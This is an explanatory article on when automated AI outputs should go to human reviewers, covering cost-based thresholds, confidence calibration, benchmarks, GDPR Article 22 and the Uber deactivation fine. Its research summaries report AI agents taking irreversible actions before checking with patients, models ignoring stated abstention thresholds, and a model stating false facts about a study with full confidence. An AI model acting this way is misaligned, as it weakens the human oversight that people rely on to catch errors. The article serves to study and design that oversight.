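# When AI outputs should go to a human reviewer: disputes, bias allegations, misrepresented credentials and data deletion requests

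## What is an escalation trigger?

Many organisations let artificial intelligence (AI) systems answer customers, score job applicants, settle small claims or write descriptions of people without an employee checking each result. Some results are wrong, and others raise a question that a person ought to settle, such as whether a decision was discriminatory. An escalation trigger is an event or measurement that moves a case from automated handling to a human reviewer. It can be a low confidence score, a customer's complaint or a rule that a person decides every account closure.

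A human reviewer is a person with the information and the authority to change an automated output. An organisation can easily assign someone who has neither. In a recruitment example from the UK's data protection regulator, the Information Commissioner's Office (ICO), a hiring manager weighs up one candidate's score, profile and answers, but rejects another with a click because the automated score was low. Under the ICO's *meaningful human involvement* guidance, that click is not meaningful human involvement. Under the ICO's draft guidance on automated decision-making (ADM), *What are the ADM safeguards?* (2026), a reviewer should have suitable training, the relevant data that the system used, any new evidence from the person affected, and discretion to alter the decision.

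Reviewers' authority also depends on whether they can be punished for using it. The EU's Platform Work Directive, a 2024 law on people who find work through apps, requires platforms to give their overseers the power to override automated decisions. It also protects those overseers from dismissal or discipline for doing their job.

Escalated cases wait in a review queue, which has an order and deadlines. If reviewers take cases in the order they arrive, an error that endangers a patient may wait behind many complaints about spelling. A trigger can fail by not sending a case that should have reached a human reviewer (a missed escalation) or by sending one that the system would have handled correctly alone (a needless escalation), and reducing one kind of failure usually increases the other.

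### A nurse and a hiring platform

Suppose a UK platform supplies hospitals with temporary nurses. An AI system reads each nurse's CV and references, writes a short profile and gives a score out of 100, and hospitals see the highest scores first. One nurse, who scored 41, is licensed in adult nursing, but her profile lists her as a licensed children's nurse because the system mistook a placement on a children's ward for a qualification.

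She writes to the platform's chat assistant that the score is unfair and that she suspects the system marks women down for career breaks. She also says that she has never been a children's nurse, and she asks the platform to delete everything it holds about her.

The nurse is invented, but her situation is realistic. *EU Delays on Gig Worker Rights Leave Millions Without Protection* (Simet and Bacciarelli, 2026) describes how hiring and task assignment by algorithm spread from food delivery and ride-hailing to health and care work. *Digital labour platforms decide who gets to work* (Wang, 2026) discusses freelancers who stay on online marketplaces for months as invitations stop coming, and the role of rankings and ratings. The nurse could lose shifts because of a score of 41 without anyone ever rejecting her.

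### Three sources of triggers

Some triggers come from the system's own measurements. *AI Assurance* (2026), a testing strategy for company AI systems, sends an output to a person before anyone acts on it if its automated evaluation score falls below a set threshold. The right threshold depends on how much harm errors cause and how much effort reviews take. *BLINDSPOT* (2026), a benchmark for the safety of AI agents, has a broader list of triggers. It also sends a case to a person when several automated judges reach materially different verdicts, or when the evidence supports more than one reading of what happened.

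A repeated error can also trigger escalation. *Collaborative Human-Agent Protocol (CHAP)* (Shahid, Suttie and Black, 2026) proposes a standard way to record work that people and AI agents do together. In one of its scenarios, a support team logs the same wrong-policy error three times in a shift and alerts the engineers.

An escalation signal is more useful when it includes a reason. *LLM Performance Predictors* (2026), a study of content moderation, separates a lack of evidence from a gap in the policy. Shahid and colleagues let an agent decline a task for insufficient evidence, a policy conflict or a limit on its authority. Different reasons call for different people, because someone who can obtain a missing document often has no power to add a rule to the policy.

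Such measurements are poor at catching mistakes the system is confident about. The nurse's CV mentions a children's ward, so the system may well have given the false licence a high confidence score, but the nurse knew at once that it was wrong.

Some triggers are raised by people, through a dispute, a complaint or a request, and the difficulty is recognising them. The ICO says that people can challenge the accuracy of their personal data without using legal wording, and can do so aloud to any employee. Deletion requests can be just as informal, and the ICO's *Your right to get your data deleted* tells people that they can contact any part of an organisation to make one. A trigger that fires only when someone fills in the correct web form will therefore miss valid requests. If the chat assistant answers the nurse with a paragraph on how scoring works and closes the conversation, the platform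 has missed at least one escalation, and quite possibly four.

The last source of triggers is rules, which send a whole category of cases to people whatever the system's confidence. For example, the Platform Work Directive (EUR-Lex text) requires a human being to make any decision to restrict, suspend or terminate a worker's account. All but four member states missed the 2 December 2026 deadline for applying it, as Stawiska (2026) reports in *Only four EU countries met the deadline to implement law*. Such a rule causes many needless escalations, but it keeps serious cases from depending on a confidence score.

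Even an escalation rule depends on something recognising the cases it covers. In an insurance scenario from Shahid and colleagues, a caller reporting a car accident mentions in passing that he was driving to his mother's funeral. The intake software flags the bereavement, and the insurer's policy sends the claim to a senior handler within four hours, however small the claim. If the software misses the remark, the claim isn't escalated under that policy.

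### The path of an escalated case

A case starts with intake, which means making a dated record of what arrived. The date matters because, under the ICO's guidance, the one-month time limit for a correction request runs from the day the organisation receives it, even if the message first goes to the wrong inbox.

Next, a person or a program has to recognise every trigger in the message. Software that allows one category per ticket would file the nurse's message as a score complaint and miss the other triggers. The ICO suggests that organisations check with the requester that they have understood the request, which would take one short reply here.

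Organisations can easily overlook the next choice, which is whether to suspend the output during the review. The ICO's *Right to restrict processing* recommends restricting data automatically while the organisation checks its accuracy. Restriction means that the organisation may store the data but, with a few exceptions, not use it. It can move the data to another system, make it unavailable to users or take it off a website, and it must normally tell anyone who has already received the data about the restriction. In the nurse's case, hiding only the licence line and the score would remove the doubtful data and leave her available for shifts, provided that the platform does not rank a missing score as a zero. If the platform hid her whole profile, it would stop her getting work because she complained.

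Escalated outputs are then routed to reviewers by skill and urgency. In the CHAP draft, each task can carry labels for its criticality, deadline and risk level, and each organisation writes its own policy for using them. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* (2026), a guide to operating AI programming agents, adds that a named person or role has to own the decision, or the escalation cannot end in an accountable verdict. This condition applies well beyond programming, and a shared mailbox does not meet it.

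The reviewer then receives a handover file. Published designs overlap a good deal. The *BLINDSPOT* packet holds the relevant policy, the disputed exchange, the state of the system before and after, each automated judge's verdict and the reason they disagreed. In *Human-on-the-Loop Orchestration for AI-Assisted Legal Discovery* (2026), a design for lawyers who sort documents for litigation, the lawyer sees the document, the system's reasoning, the signal that caused the escalation and some suggested answers. Neither design starts from a complaint, so a file for the nurse's case needs more:

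- the profile and score exactly as hospitals saw them, with the version of the system that produced them
- the CV, references and other data that the system used
- the nurse's message in her own words, and any evidence she sent
- the trigger, and the policy or legal duty behind it
- what the platform has already suspended, and whom it has told
- the deadline, the owner of the decision and the other open routes

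The system's own reasoning deserves some caution. *Engineering Reliable Coding Agents* advises against counting an explanation as evidence unless it makes a check possible. The system may explain fluently why the CV suggests a children's nurse, but confirming her licence requires an entry in the official register.

After studying the file, the reviewer upholds, changes or withdraws the output. Shahid and colleagues recommend that the reviewer record what changed and why, and whether the change refined the system's decision or replaced it. Rewording a clumsy sentence in the profile is a refinement, while raising the score from 41 to 70 is a replacement. Repeated replacements suggest a problem with the system's decisions, and repeated refinements suggest a problem with its wording.

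The platform then needs to tell the nurse the result. If it concludes that its data were accurate, it must give her reasons and tell her that she can complain to the regulator or go to court. As the ICO explains, it must also tell her before it lifts the restriction, so that the old score does not reappear without her knowledge.

The ICO wants organisations to keep a record of how the human reviewed the decision, but a permanent log full of personal details conflicts with a right to deletion. Shahid and colleagues list this conflict among the unsolved problems of their design. For now, they suggest that the log hold references and digital fingerprints of sensitive files, with the files stored elsewhere.

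The last step is to correct similar cases, so that one complaint can also help people who never complained. In another scenario from Shahid and colleagues, the founder of a small software company traces a disputed refund and finds that the same version of a support bot had quoted the same wrong policy in seven other tickets. The hiring platform should likewise search for every profile that misreports a ward placement as a licence. The ICO warns that if reviewers regularly change decisions that people challenge, the system may be at fault.

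### Review before, after and by sample

A person can review an AI output before it takes effect, after someone objects to it, or as part of a periodic sample. An organisation may need all three, since each catches errors the others miss.

Review beforehand prevents harm but adds delay and takes staff time. If the hiring platform had checked every licence against the official register before publication, no hospital would have seen the error. Shahid and colleagues describe a trial mode in which a person checks every result from a new agent. Once the agent has proved fit for wider use, their example policy, with illustrative thresholds, keeps full review for high-stakes tasks and for confidence below 0.70. Results between 0.70 and 0.85 get a spot check, and those above 0.85 are sampled or not reviewed.

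Review after an objection brings in facts that only the affected person has, but it reaches only people who notice a problem and speak up. Sampling also covers people who don't object. *AI Assurance* describes a scheme in which people periodically review a representative sample of all outputs, including those with high scores, to find kinds of failure that the automated tests do not yet cover. Low scores for women with career breaks are one such failure, because each score might look reasonable on its own and the pattern might show up only across hundreds of profiles.

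Spot checks cannot replace review on request. The ICO says they do not meet a person's right to human intervention, because the person does not start them. The Platform Work Directive combines three kinds of review: a human must decide on account suspensions, workers can request a review of automated decisions on other matters, and platforms must evaluate the overall effects of their systems at least every two years.

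### Why one message needs four routes

The four parts of the nurse's message raise different questions. A single reviewer could in principle handle them all, but few people can answer all four.

| Part of the message | Question to settle | Suitable reviewer | Timing |
|---|---|---|---|
| The score is unfair | Is 41 a fair score on correct facts? | A recruiter who knows nursing and can change scores | One month under the ICO's draft guidance, if the score counts as a significant automated decision; two weeks for a review under the EU directive |
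| The licence is wrong | What does the official register show? | Credentials staff | One month at most; the same day in practice, since a hospital may rely on it |
| The system is biased | Do women with career breaks score lower across many profiles? | A data analyst with an equality lawyer | Data secured at once; the analysis takes longer |
| Delete my data | Which data must go, and which may stay? | A data protection specialist | One month to respond |

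The law treats the nurse's complaints about the score and the licence on her profile differently. Data are inaccurate if they are incorrect or misleading on a matter of fact, and the licence is a matter of fact. The score is closer to an opinion, and the ICO notes that an opinion clearly recorded as one is hard to call inaccurate. She may therefore get further by contesting the decision based on the score, where she has a legal right to do so.

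The routes also depend on one another. If the system compared her with children's nurses, the false licence may be the whole reason she scored 41, and a reviewer who looks at the score before anyone corrects the licence will be judging her by the wrong licence. The bias analysis needs the original profile and score, so the platform has to save a copy of both before it corrects anything.

Deletion is the most dangerous part to automate. A program that carried out the nurse's request within minutes would destroy the evidence for her own allegation. According to the ICO's *right to erasure*, the right to deletion is not absolute. The ICO describes restriction as an alternative, in which the platform can keep data that she needs for a legal claim but stop using them for anything else. She may not know about this option, so whoever coordinates the four routes should ask her, before anyone deletes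 anything, whether she wants the data deleted now or kept until someone has examined the score.

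## Which warning signs can the system detect, and where should the threshold sit?

If a system can estimate its own chance of being right, a simple cost comparison gives the threshold for escalation. Let p be the chance that an output is right, c_l the cost of a review (l for labour) and c_w the cost of acting on a wrong output. Escalating costs c_l. Acting costs nothing if the output is right and c_w if it is wrong, so its expected cost is (1 − p) × c_w. Escalation is cheaper when

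c_l < (1 − p) × c_w

which rearranges to

p < 1 − c_l / c_w

The right-hand side of the last line is the threshold, which depends only on the ratio of the two costs. If an error costs four times as much as a review, the threshold is 75%. At ten times it is 90%, and at fifty times it is 98%.

In *Act or Escalate?*, DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju (2026) prove that when the estimates of p are accurate, no other threshold gives a lower expected cost. They build on older ideas. Charles Elkan's 2001 work on cost-sensitive learning set thresholds for classifiers whose mistakes differ in cost. Selective prediction, which Yonatan Geifman and Ran El-Yaniv applied to deep neural networks in 2017, lets a classifier decline the cases it is least sure of. Learning to defer, which David Madras and colleagues (2018) and Hussein Mozannar and David Sontag (2020) developed, sends declined cases to an expert and trains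 the classifier together with the rule for handing cases over.

### A worked example

Suppose a company pays 6 dollars for each review and loses 120 dollars on each error it acts on. Its confidence threshold is 1 − 6/120, or 95%. Of the 10,000 outputs its system produces in a day, 800 fall below the threshold and go to reviewers, and the other 9,200 go out without review. *Provable Limits and Certified Deferral for Verbalized Uncertainty in Small Language Models* (2026) gives the usual names for the two quantities to watch. Coverage is the share of cases the system handles alone (here 92%), and risk is the share of those it gets wrong. If the risk is 2%, 184 errors still go out every day.

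On these figures, more reviewing would cost the company more than it saves, even though errors cost 22,080 dollars a day and reviews cost 4,800. Reviewing the other 9,200 outputs would cost 55,200 dollars, or 300 dollars for each error found, while each error costs 120 dollars.

The 120 dollars is therefore the most important number in the calculation and the easiest to get wrong, because a company may count the refund and the time spent apologising but leave out what the customer lost. If the true cost of an error were 1,200 dollars, the threshold would be 99.5%.

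Different mistakes also need different thresholds. *Cost-Aware Post-Hoc Deferral Under Calibration and Shift* (2026), an environmental case study, gives an example where a missed problem costs 100 times as much as a review and a false alarm costs three times as much. A verdict of "no problem" should then go to a reviewer if its chance of being wrong is above 1%, and a verdict of "problem" only if that chance is above 33.3%. Mistakes on the hiring platform from the nurse's case are similarly unequal. Listing a licence the nurse does not hold could endanger a patient, while omitting one she does hold means she loses some shifts until someone corrects her profile.

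The formula assumes that reviewers are always right. *Knowing When to Ask for Help* (Shaikh, 2026) drops that assumption for a weaker AI model that hands tasks to a stronger one, and the same arithmetic applies to human reviewers. The reviewer's accuracy replaces the 1 in the formula. If the company's reviewers are right 97% of the time, the threshold falls from 95% to 92%, because a review that can be wrong is worth less. Reviewer capacity also matters. *When Should AI Agents Ask?* (2026) cites the restaurant-booking company OpenTable, whose escalation thresholds can change when staffing is tight.

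The formula works well in practice when the estimates of p are good. *Confidence Is Not a Promise* (2026) tested it on Portuguese-language data, with an error costing ten times as much as a review. For one well-calibrated system, the formula's 90% threshold cost the equivalent of 0.248 reviews per item, compared with 0.234 for a threshold tuned on past cases. The study also criticises the common shortcut of choosing the threshold that maximises F1, a standard accuracy measure. F1 doesn't account for costs, so the threshold it gives is wrong wherever an error costs more than a review.

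### When the confidence score is wrong

A system is well calibrated if about 90% of the outputs it marks as 90% certain are right. Suppose the company's system is overconfident by 5 points, so that outputs marked 95% are right only 90% of the time. The company's 95% threshold is then in effect a 90% threshold. An output with a 91% chance of being right goes out without review at an expected cost of 10.80 dollars, when a review would have cost 6. A system that is underconfident by 5 points would never report more than 95%, so nearly everything would go to reviewers. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju show that the expected cost rises with the size of the bias in both directions.

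An organisation can correct a steady bias by comparing past scores with outcomes and adjusting new scores to match. However, the bias often varies between groups of cases, and a company that checks only the average can miss large errors. In one set of experiments, GPT-5-mini's estimate of its own accuracy averaged 80%, close to its actual 78%, but it was up to 38 points too low on some groups of loan applications and up to 27 points too high on some groups of online comments.

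Good calibration is also not enough. A system that is right 90% of the time and gives every output a confidence score of 90% is perfectly calibrated, but its scores don't help in choosing which outputs to review.

ffrench-Constant, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *ConfidenceBench*, asked 15 models 200 unpublished multiple-choice questions and had them state the probability that each answer was right. They used the Brier score, which is the average squared gap between the stated probability and the outcome (1 for right, 0 for wrong). Lower is better, and someone who guessed among four options and always stated 25% would score 0.1875. Claude Opus 4.6 and Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview both scored 0.103, about the same as a human volunteer, but five of the 15 models did worse than the guesser. The worst was Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite, one of the newer models in the test, so an organisation cannot assume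 that an upgrade will improve its confidence scores.

Later models vary just as much. *Clean Scores, Buried Evidence, and Confident Wrong* (Sánchez, 2026) tested six models on questions about a set of financial documents. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol put nearly all its answers at 90% confidence or higher. Those answers averaged about 98% confidence, but about 82% were right. When the model had only the relevant documents, it put all 123 of its answers in that top band, so a 90% threshold would have sent none to a reviewer, although 17% were wrong. Anthropic's Fable 5 was almost perfectly calibrated in its top band on the same task, but 4.6 points overconfident when irrelevant documents surrounded the evidence. These gaps between confidence and accuracy may be somewhat overstated, since an audit found that the automatic grader had marked some correct answers wrong.

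In *Rethinking Verbalized Confidence for LLM-as-a-Judge* (2026), which tested models that grade other models' work, newer models' verdicts matched their stated confidence better than older models' did. But the most accurate model is not always the best at withholding wrong answers. On a knowledge test by the benchmarking company Artificial Analysis, Claude Fable 5.2 has the highest accuracy, at 79%, while two Gemini 4 models have the lowest hallucination rates, at 4%.

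### What models do when the choice is theirs

Many organisations leave the decision to the model and simply tell it to ask a person when unsure. The model then applies a threshold that nobody has set. DosSantos DiSorbo and Ju measured this hidden threshold in eight models, using records of real human decisions: whether hotel guests cancelled, whether lenders approved loans, whether people found online comments toxic and which of two films a viewer preferred. (They also ran a set of moral dilemmas as a side test.)

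The model first predicted the human decision with the help of a hint, such as that 91% of applicants with a credit score above 700 got their loan. It then saw its own prediction and chose whether to act on it or escalate. The researchers varied the accuracy stated in the hint to find the level at which each model escalated half the time. The last column of the table applies the cost formula in reverse to show the error cost that would justify that threshold.

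| Model | Hidden threshold | Cost of an error that would justify it |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5-mini | 53% | 2.1 reviews |
| Qwen3.5-9B | 56% | 2.3 reviews |
| Qwen3.5-397B | 81% | 5.3 reviews |
| Mistral Small 24B | 85% | 6.7 reviews |
| GPT-5-nano | 91% | 11 reviews |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 92% | 12.5 reviews |
| Llama 3.3 70B | over 100% | none |
| Mixtral 8x7B | over 100% | none |

A threshold over 100% means that, by the researchers' estimate, the model would escalate more than half its cases even if every prediction were right. None of the eight models would suit the company in the example, where an error costs as much as 20 reviews. Six would act without review too often, and the other two would send reviewers too many cases. Size and model family do not predict the threshold, since the two GPT-5 models differ by 38 points.

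The researchers then removed the hints and used each model's escalation rate to infer its estimate of its own accuracy. The models were overconfident in 201 of 304 combinations of model and type of case. Confidence and caution were largely separate. Mixtral 8x7B, for example, greatly overestimated its accuracy but still escalated most of the time.

Telling the model how much worse an error was than an escalation helped, mainly when the model could also reason at length before deciding. When an error counted as four times as bad as an escalation, Qwen3.5-9B made the better choice by that measure 62% of the time. Telling it the ratio raised this only to 64%, and extended reasoning alone made no difference, but the two together raised it to 79%. GPT-5-mini went from 65% to 87% with both.

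Fine-tuning (further training on examples) worked best. The researchers trained Qwen3.5-9B on answers that took the accuracy from the hint and calculated the expected cost. The model then made the right choice almost every time, even on the film data, which it had not seen in training. But when the researchers removed the hint, the model invented an accuracy figure, usually between 75% and 85%, and at the four-to-one cost ratio it chose correctly only 48% to 68% of the time. Fine-tuning had taught it to do the arithmetic, but it still needed a reliable estimate of p, which few real cases provide.

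An organisation can instead apply the threshold in ordinary software. Wang, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *Are LLM Decisions Faithful to Verbal Confidence?*, offered models one point for a right answer, nothing for abstaining and a penalty of up to 100 points for a wrong answer. At the highest penalty, a model should answer only if it is at least 99% sure, but the models still answered nearly everything. When the researchers themselves applied the threshold to the models' stated confidence, all ten models scored better on a set of very hard questions. At high penalties, all ten still averaged below the zero they would have scored by never answering.

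*Abstention Is Not Threshold Compliance* (2026) reviews one experiment in which an instruction to abstain changed models' behaviour more than the size of the penalty did, and another in which GPT-4o abstained on 47% of questions although its instructions set the threshold at 10%. A threshold written into a prompt is therefore a weak control, and an organisation that relies on one needs to measure how the model responds to it.

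### Do newer models ask for help?

The eight models in *Act or Escalate?* are well behind the current ones. The nearest evidence on newer models comes from *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* by Trinh, Elfeki and colleagues (2026), which tests whether AI agents notice that they lack information. It removed, blurred or contradicted three to five essential facts in each of 300 programming and database tasks. The agent could question a simulated colleague, who answered only if the question addressed a real gap. In April 2026, GPT-5.4 solved 86% of the database tasks when it had all the facts and 17% when it had to decide whether to ask. It asked about fewer than a quarter of the gaps. Claude Opus 4.6's success rate fell from 91% to 39%.

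Models have improved much since then. The current leaderboard for Scale Labs' *HiL-Bench (Human-in-Loop Benchmark)* appears to rank models by the share of all tasks they solve within three attempts. Meta's Muse Wonder scores 79.7, Claude Fable 5.2 scores 77.3 and GPT-6 Astra scores 65.3, while GPT-5.4 scores 9.7. The best scores are now close to what the April models achieved on tasks with nothing missing. Some of the gain may come from practice on similar material, because two thirds of the tasks are public and Trinh and colleagues found that training improves this skill.

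These results concern gaps that an agent can discover while it works. They are less informative about cases where the agent has all the documents it expects but misreads one, as the hiring platform's system did with the nurse's CV.

### Missing, stale and conflicting information

A file can contain obvious warnings while the confidence score stays high. Zheng, Yao and colleagues (2026), in *Auditing Escalation Reliability in Healthcare LLM Agents*, tested this in October 2026 with 400 invented episodes of healthcare office work. They wrote 40 scenarios, each in two wordings and five versions. One version was complete, and the other four each had a different problem: a missing essential fact, an outdated summary, a contradiction, or a danger sign that arrived after the request. The model could answer, ask for clarification, abstain or escalate. For example, when asked to renew a routine thyroid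 prescription, it should answer if the file is complete, ask if the dose is missing, and escalate if the patient later reports palpitations, tremor and weight loss.

The researchers told five small open-weight models (which anyone can download) to look for these problems, and warned them that a missed escalation was worse than a needless one. Of the 100 test episodes that called for escalation, each model missed between 32 and 97. The strongest, a version of Qwen3.5-9B, chose an acceptable action in 97% of complete episodes, 94% of those with a stale summary, 78% of those with conflicting information and 69% of those with missing information. The smallest model got none of the conflicting episodes right.

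Several models identified the danger but responded too mildly. In one episode, a patient was due to receive potassium because a morning test had shown a low level, but a newer result was dangerously high and possibly faulty. Gemma-3-4B described the risk correctly but abstained, with 95% confidence, when it should have alerted someone.

The models' stated confidence was a poor trigger for human review. It averaged between 83% and 95% depending on the model, and hardly differed between right and wrong decisions. When a wrong decision was compared with a right one, both picked at random, confidence was lower for the wrong one between 48% and 77% of the time. Chance would give 50%, and a useful score would be lower for the wrong one nearly always. The best rule the researchers found using confidence alone changed none of the models' decisions.

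Simple rules that searched the text for phrases indicating a contradiction, a missing fact or a dangerous symptom did better. Combined with the confidence score, they reduced missed escalations to between 12% and 24%, but they also escalated 7% to 17% of the episodes that needed no escalation. The rules did just as well or better without the confidence score.

However, the rules worked only on the wording their designers expected. In a separate test, they caught all 30 expected phrases but none of the 30 paraphrases, so "shortness of breath" set off an alarm and "dyspnea" did not. One rule meant to find a numb arm also fired on "pharmacy, lot number". Software that compared meanings caught 90% of the paraphrased danger signs but only 30% of the paraphrases for missing information.

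The study is limited because a single author decided what the right actions were, no clinician checked them, and the models were far smaller than the leading ones. *PatientAgentBench* (Vatanparvar, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) tested larger models in 1,200 simulated conversations with patients. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 met the minimum standard for clinical safety in 98% and 99% of conversations, but they met the minimum standard for triage (finding out how urgent a problem is and recommending the right level of care) in only 88% and 76%. Agents often carried out an administrative request, such as booking an appointment, without first asking about symptoms. The same two models also graded the conversations, although their scores were usually within one point of clinicians' scores on a five-point scale.

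### Signals beyond confidence

In the cost formula, a confidence score is the system's own estimate of p. Contradictions and repeated failures are separate evidence that p is low. Irreversible actions and sensitive topics raise c_w instead, because they make an error more serious, however likely the output is to be right.

Contradictions are among the easier problems to detect, but only if the system has both sources. When Trinh and colleagues gave Claude Opus 4.6 only the task description, it found 11% of the gaps in the database tasks, down from 61% with full access. Detection fell least for contradictions, since both conflicting statements often appeared in the description. The nurse's false licence contradicts the official register, but the system can detect this only if it consults the register.

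Repeated failure is easy to count. *A2H* (Liang, Cui and colleagues, 2026) proposes a protocol in which an agent calls a person when it gets stuck in a loop or reaches its step limit. A customer rephrasing the same question several times is a similar signal, and that customer is probably frustrated. Counting failures identifies agents that are stuck, but not an agent that finishes the wrong task on its first attempt.

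For irreversible actions, requiring approval every time is simpler than setting a confidence threshold. If a mistaken deletion would cost $10,000 and a review costs $6, the threshold is 99.94%, and none of the confidence scores described above is accurate enough to separate 99.94% from 99%. Liang and colleagues mark certain actions in advance as needing approval, such as transferring funds or deleting a database. In their demonstration, an agent repairing an online checkout service has to wait for an engineer's approval before it restarts the system.

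Without such a rule, agents can act too soon. Vatanparvar and colleagues found that weaker models often took irreversible steps before checking with the patient. One patient asked in response whether the agent had really sent the request. Some actions only look reversible. The nurse cannot get back the shifts she lost because of her score of 41, even if the hiring platform withdraws it.

Sensitive topics, such as suicide, bereavement or a threat of legal action, also justify a rule, because models can recognise a topic and still handle it badly. In the same study, the most common safety failure was noticing a patient's suicidal thoughts but not giving them a crisis line number. Almost all of the rare outright failures among the best models were of this kind. Crude topic rules, however, escalate too many cases. In the healthcare episodes that Zheng and colleagues wrote, the search rules escalated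 notes that mentioned suicidal thoughts only as past history or to rule them out. Reviewers who receive many such cases may pay less attention to the real ones.

### Errors that no signal marks

The 184 errors in the worked example all had confidence scores of 95% or more. Other triggers could catch any that contain a contradiction or touch on a sensitive topic, but the system cannot distinguish the rest from the 9,016 correct outputs that went out with them.

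A second model is a limited check because models tend to make the same mistakes. Sánchez looked at the questions that at least one of six models got wrong. At least four models were wrong on 47% of them. Corrected grading reduced that figure to 14%, but errors still coincided more often than chance would predict. Random sampling does not depend on any score, but it finds errors slowly. A reviewer who checked 200 of the 9,200 outputs would find about four errors and miss about 180.

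A person who already knows the facts can spot such an error at once. While helping Sánchez write the paper, Fable 5 produced accurate tables of results and three false statements about the study. The false statements were as fluent and confident as the tables. Sánchez noticed that they did not fit the study's design and confirmed this by checking the source documents.

The nurse's message about her licence may likewise be the only sign that anything is wrong. An organisation should therefore not use the original confidence score to decide whether a person reviews her dispute, because dismissing complaints about high-confidence outputs would remove the cases that the automatic triggers had missed.

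## Which disputed decisions carry a right to human review?

In some disputes, the law gives the affected person a right to human review, so the organisation must provide it. This right covers fewer decisions than people might expect. For example, these laws don't regulate a chatbot misquoting a delivery time, so the customer has to rely on the company's own policy or ordinary consumer law.

Many of these laws are modeled on Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main privacy law, which has applied since May 2018. The UK used the same text until February 2026, when it switched to a looser version. Colorado and California have their own rules, which companies must follow from January 2027.

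### The test in Article 22

Article 22 of the GDPR, formally *Regulation (EU) 2016/679 of the European Parliament and of the Council* (2016), applies when three conditions are all true:

1. Someone takes a decision about a person.
2. The decision rests solely on automated processing. This includes profiling, which means using personal data to assess or predict things such as a person's work performance, health or reliability.
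3. The decision has legal effects on the person or affects them in a similarly significant way.

Cancelling a contract has a legal effect. The regulation's preamble gives two more examples of decisions that qualify: the automatic refusal of an online credit application, and online recruitment without any human intervention.

An organisation may still take such a decision by software alone if the decision is necessary for a contract with the person, if EU or national law authorises it, or if the person has explicitly consented. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the organisation must at least let the person obtain human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. A law that authorises automated decisions must contain its own safeguards. If the decision uses sensitive data, such as health or ethnic origin, the organisation needs explicit consent or a law that serves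 a substantial public interest.

Under Article 22, therefore, a person must be involved before the decision takes effect unless an exception applies, whether or not anyone complains. If an exception applies, the decision may be fully automated, and human review starts when the affected person asks for it. The organisation then normally has a month to respond.

The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) held in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023) that Article 22 is a prohibition in principle, which applies even if nobody invokes it. The article's wording is misleading because a "right" sounds like something a person has to claim.

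The same case settled who makes the decision when one company calculates a score and another acts on it. A lender refused a loan to a woman known as OQ after SCHUFA, a German credit agency, supplied negative information about her. She asked SCHUFA what data it held and demanded that it erase some entries she believed were wrong. SCHUFA told her the score and roughly how it calculated scores, but withheld the factors and their weights as trade secrets. It also argued that its customers, such as banks, made the actual decisions.

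The CJEU disagreed, ruling that a score is itself a decision if the company receiving it "draws strongly" on it. The German court had found that banks refused a loan in almost all cases when the score was too low. The judges were worried that counting only the bank's refusal as a decision would leave a gap in protection, because SCHUFA would not have to explain its score and the bank could not explain a score it had not calculated.

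This reasoning matters for the nurse with the score of 41. Hospital staff choose whom to book, so the hiring platform could argue that people make the decisions. In the EU, that argument would fail if hospitals almost always passed over nurses with low scores. UK courts can take the judgment into account but do not have to follow it.

### The Uber case

The largest fine under Article 22 so far began with a complaint from France. In 2020, the human rights organisation Ligue des droits de l'Homme complained to CNIL, the French data protection authority, on behalf of 171 Uber drivers, and it added to the complaint in 2021 (CNIL, *Automated decisions*, 2026). The drivers objected to the information Uber gave them, to its transfers of their data outside the EU, and to software that cut them off from the platform.

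Uber has its European headquarters in Amsterdam, so the Dutch data protection authority, the Autoriteit Persoonsgegevens (AP), led the investigation. It fined Uber 10 million euros in December 2023 for failing to inform drivers, and 290 million euros in July 2024 for the data transfers. On 21 August 2026 it announced a fine of 824.99 million euros over the automated deactivations.

The AP found that between 2018 and 2022 Uber's software tracked drivers' behaviour and customers' ratings. The software temporarily deactivated a driver's account when it detected possible fraud. Sterling's *Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*, a Reuters report based on the decision, gives examples of behaviour that triggered this, including taking an unnecessary detour to raise the fare and accepting trips without intending to complete them. Low ratings also led to temporary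 deactivation, and persistently low ratings led to permanent deactivation.

The European Data Protection Board's summary, *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making*, lists two violations. Uber broke the prohibition in Article 22 by taking fully automated decisions about drivers, and it broke Article 13 by not telling them enough about those decisions. On the first violation, the AP said, "There was no human assessment here" (quoted in Paganini, 2026, *When the Algorithm Fires You*). Its deputy chair, Monique Verdier, said, "These decisions should have been looked at first by a human being" (quoted in Rijo, 2026, *Dutch regulator fines Uber 825 million euros over automated driver blocking*).

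Uber disputes both the decision and the size of the fine. In a statement in ABC News' *Uber fined nearly $1B by Dutch regulators over automated suspensions of accounts* (2026), it said the AP had examined "historic policies that were discontinued years ago", and that it offers human reviews and lets drivers appeal. It told Sterling that suspensions for suspected fraud were usually brief and that it never automated permanent deactivations. It also said few drivers were affected, citing 126 deactivations for low ratings in Europe in 2021.

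The AP based the fine on Uber's worldwide turnover, which was about 44.5 billion euros in 2025. Rijo calculates that the fine is about 1.85% of that turnover, while the legal maximum is 4%. Dividing the fine by 126 overstates the amount per driver, at about 6.5 million euros, because the 126 cover only one year of the period and leave out everyone whom the software suspended on suspicion of fraud. The count of 171 French drivers is also incomplete, because it includes only those who complained.

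Uber and the AP disagree about whether a person or software made the permanent deactivation decisions. The temporary suspensions look harder for Uber to defend. Saying they were usually brief does not rebut the finding that no human was involved, so Uber may have to argue that a short suspension is not significant enough for Article 22 to apply. According to CNIL, the AP considers the suspensions significant enough because a driver with a blocked account can't take rides or earn money.

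By October 2026 Uber had stopped the violations and appealed the fine, but no court had given a final ruling. PersonalData.io, a Swiss group that helped the drivers get their data, is preparing a class action to seek compensation for them.

### Where Uber needed a trigger

According to the AP, the software blocked accounts over a suspicion or a low rating, with nothing to trigger human review first. A simple rule that sent every proposed deactivation to a person would have been enough.

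For ratings, such a rule would have caused Uber little delay. An average rating usually falls over many trips, so a reviewer could look at the account before the rating reached the cut-off and check, for example, whether a few customers had marked the driver down for traffic.

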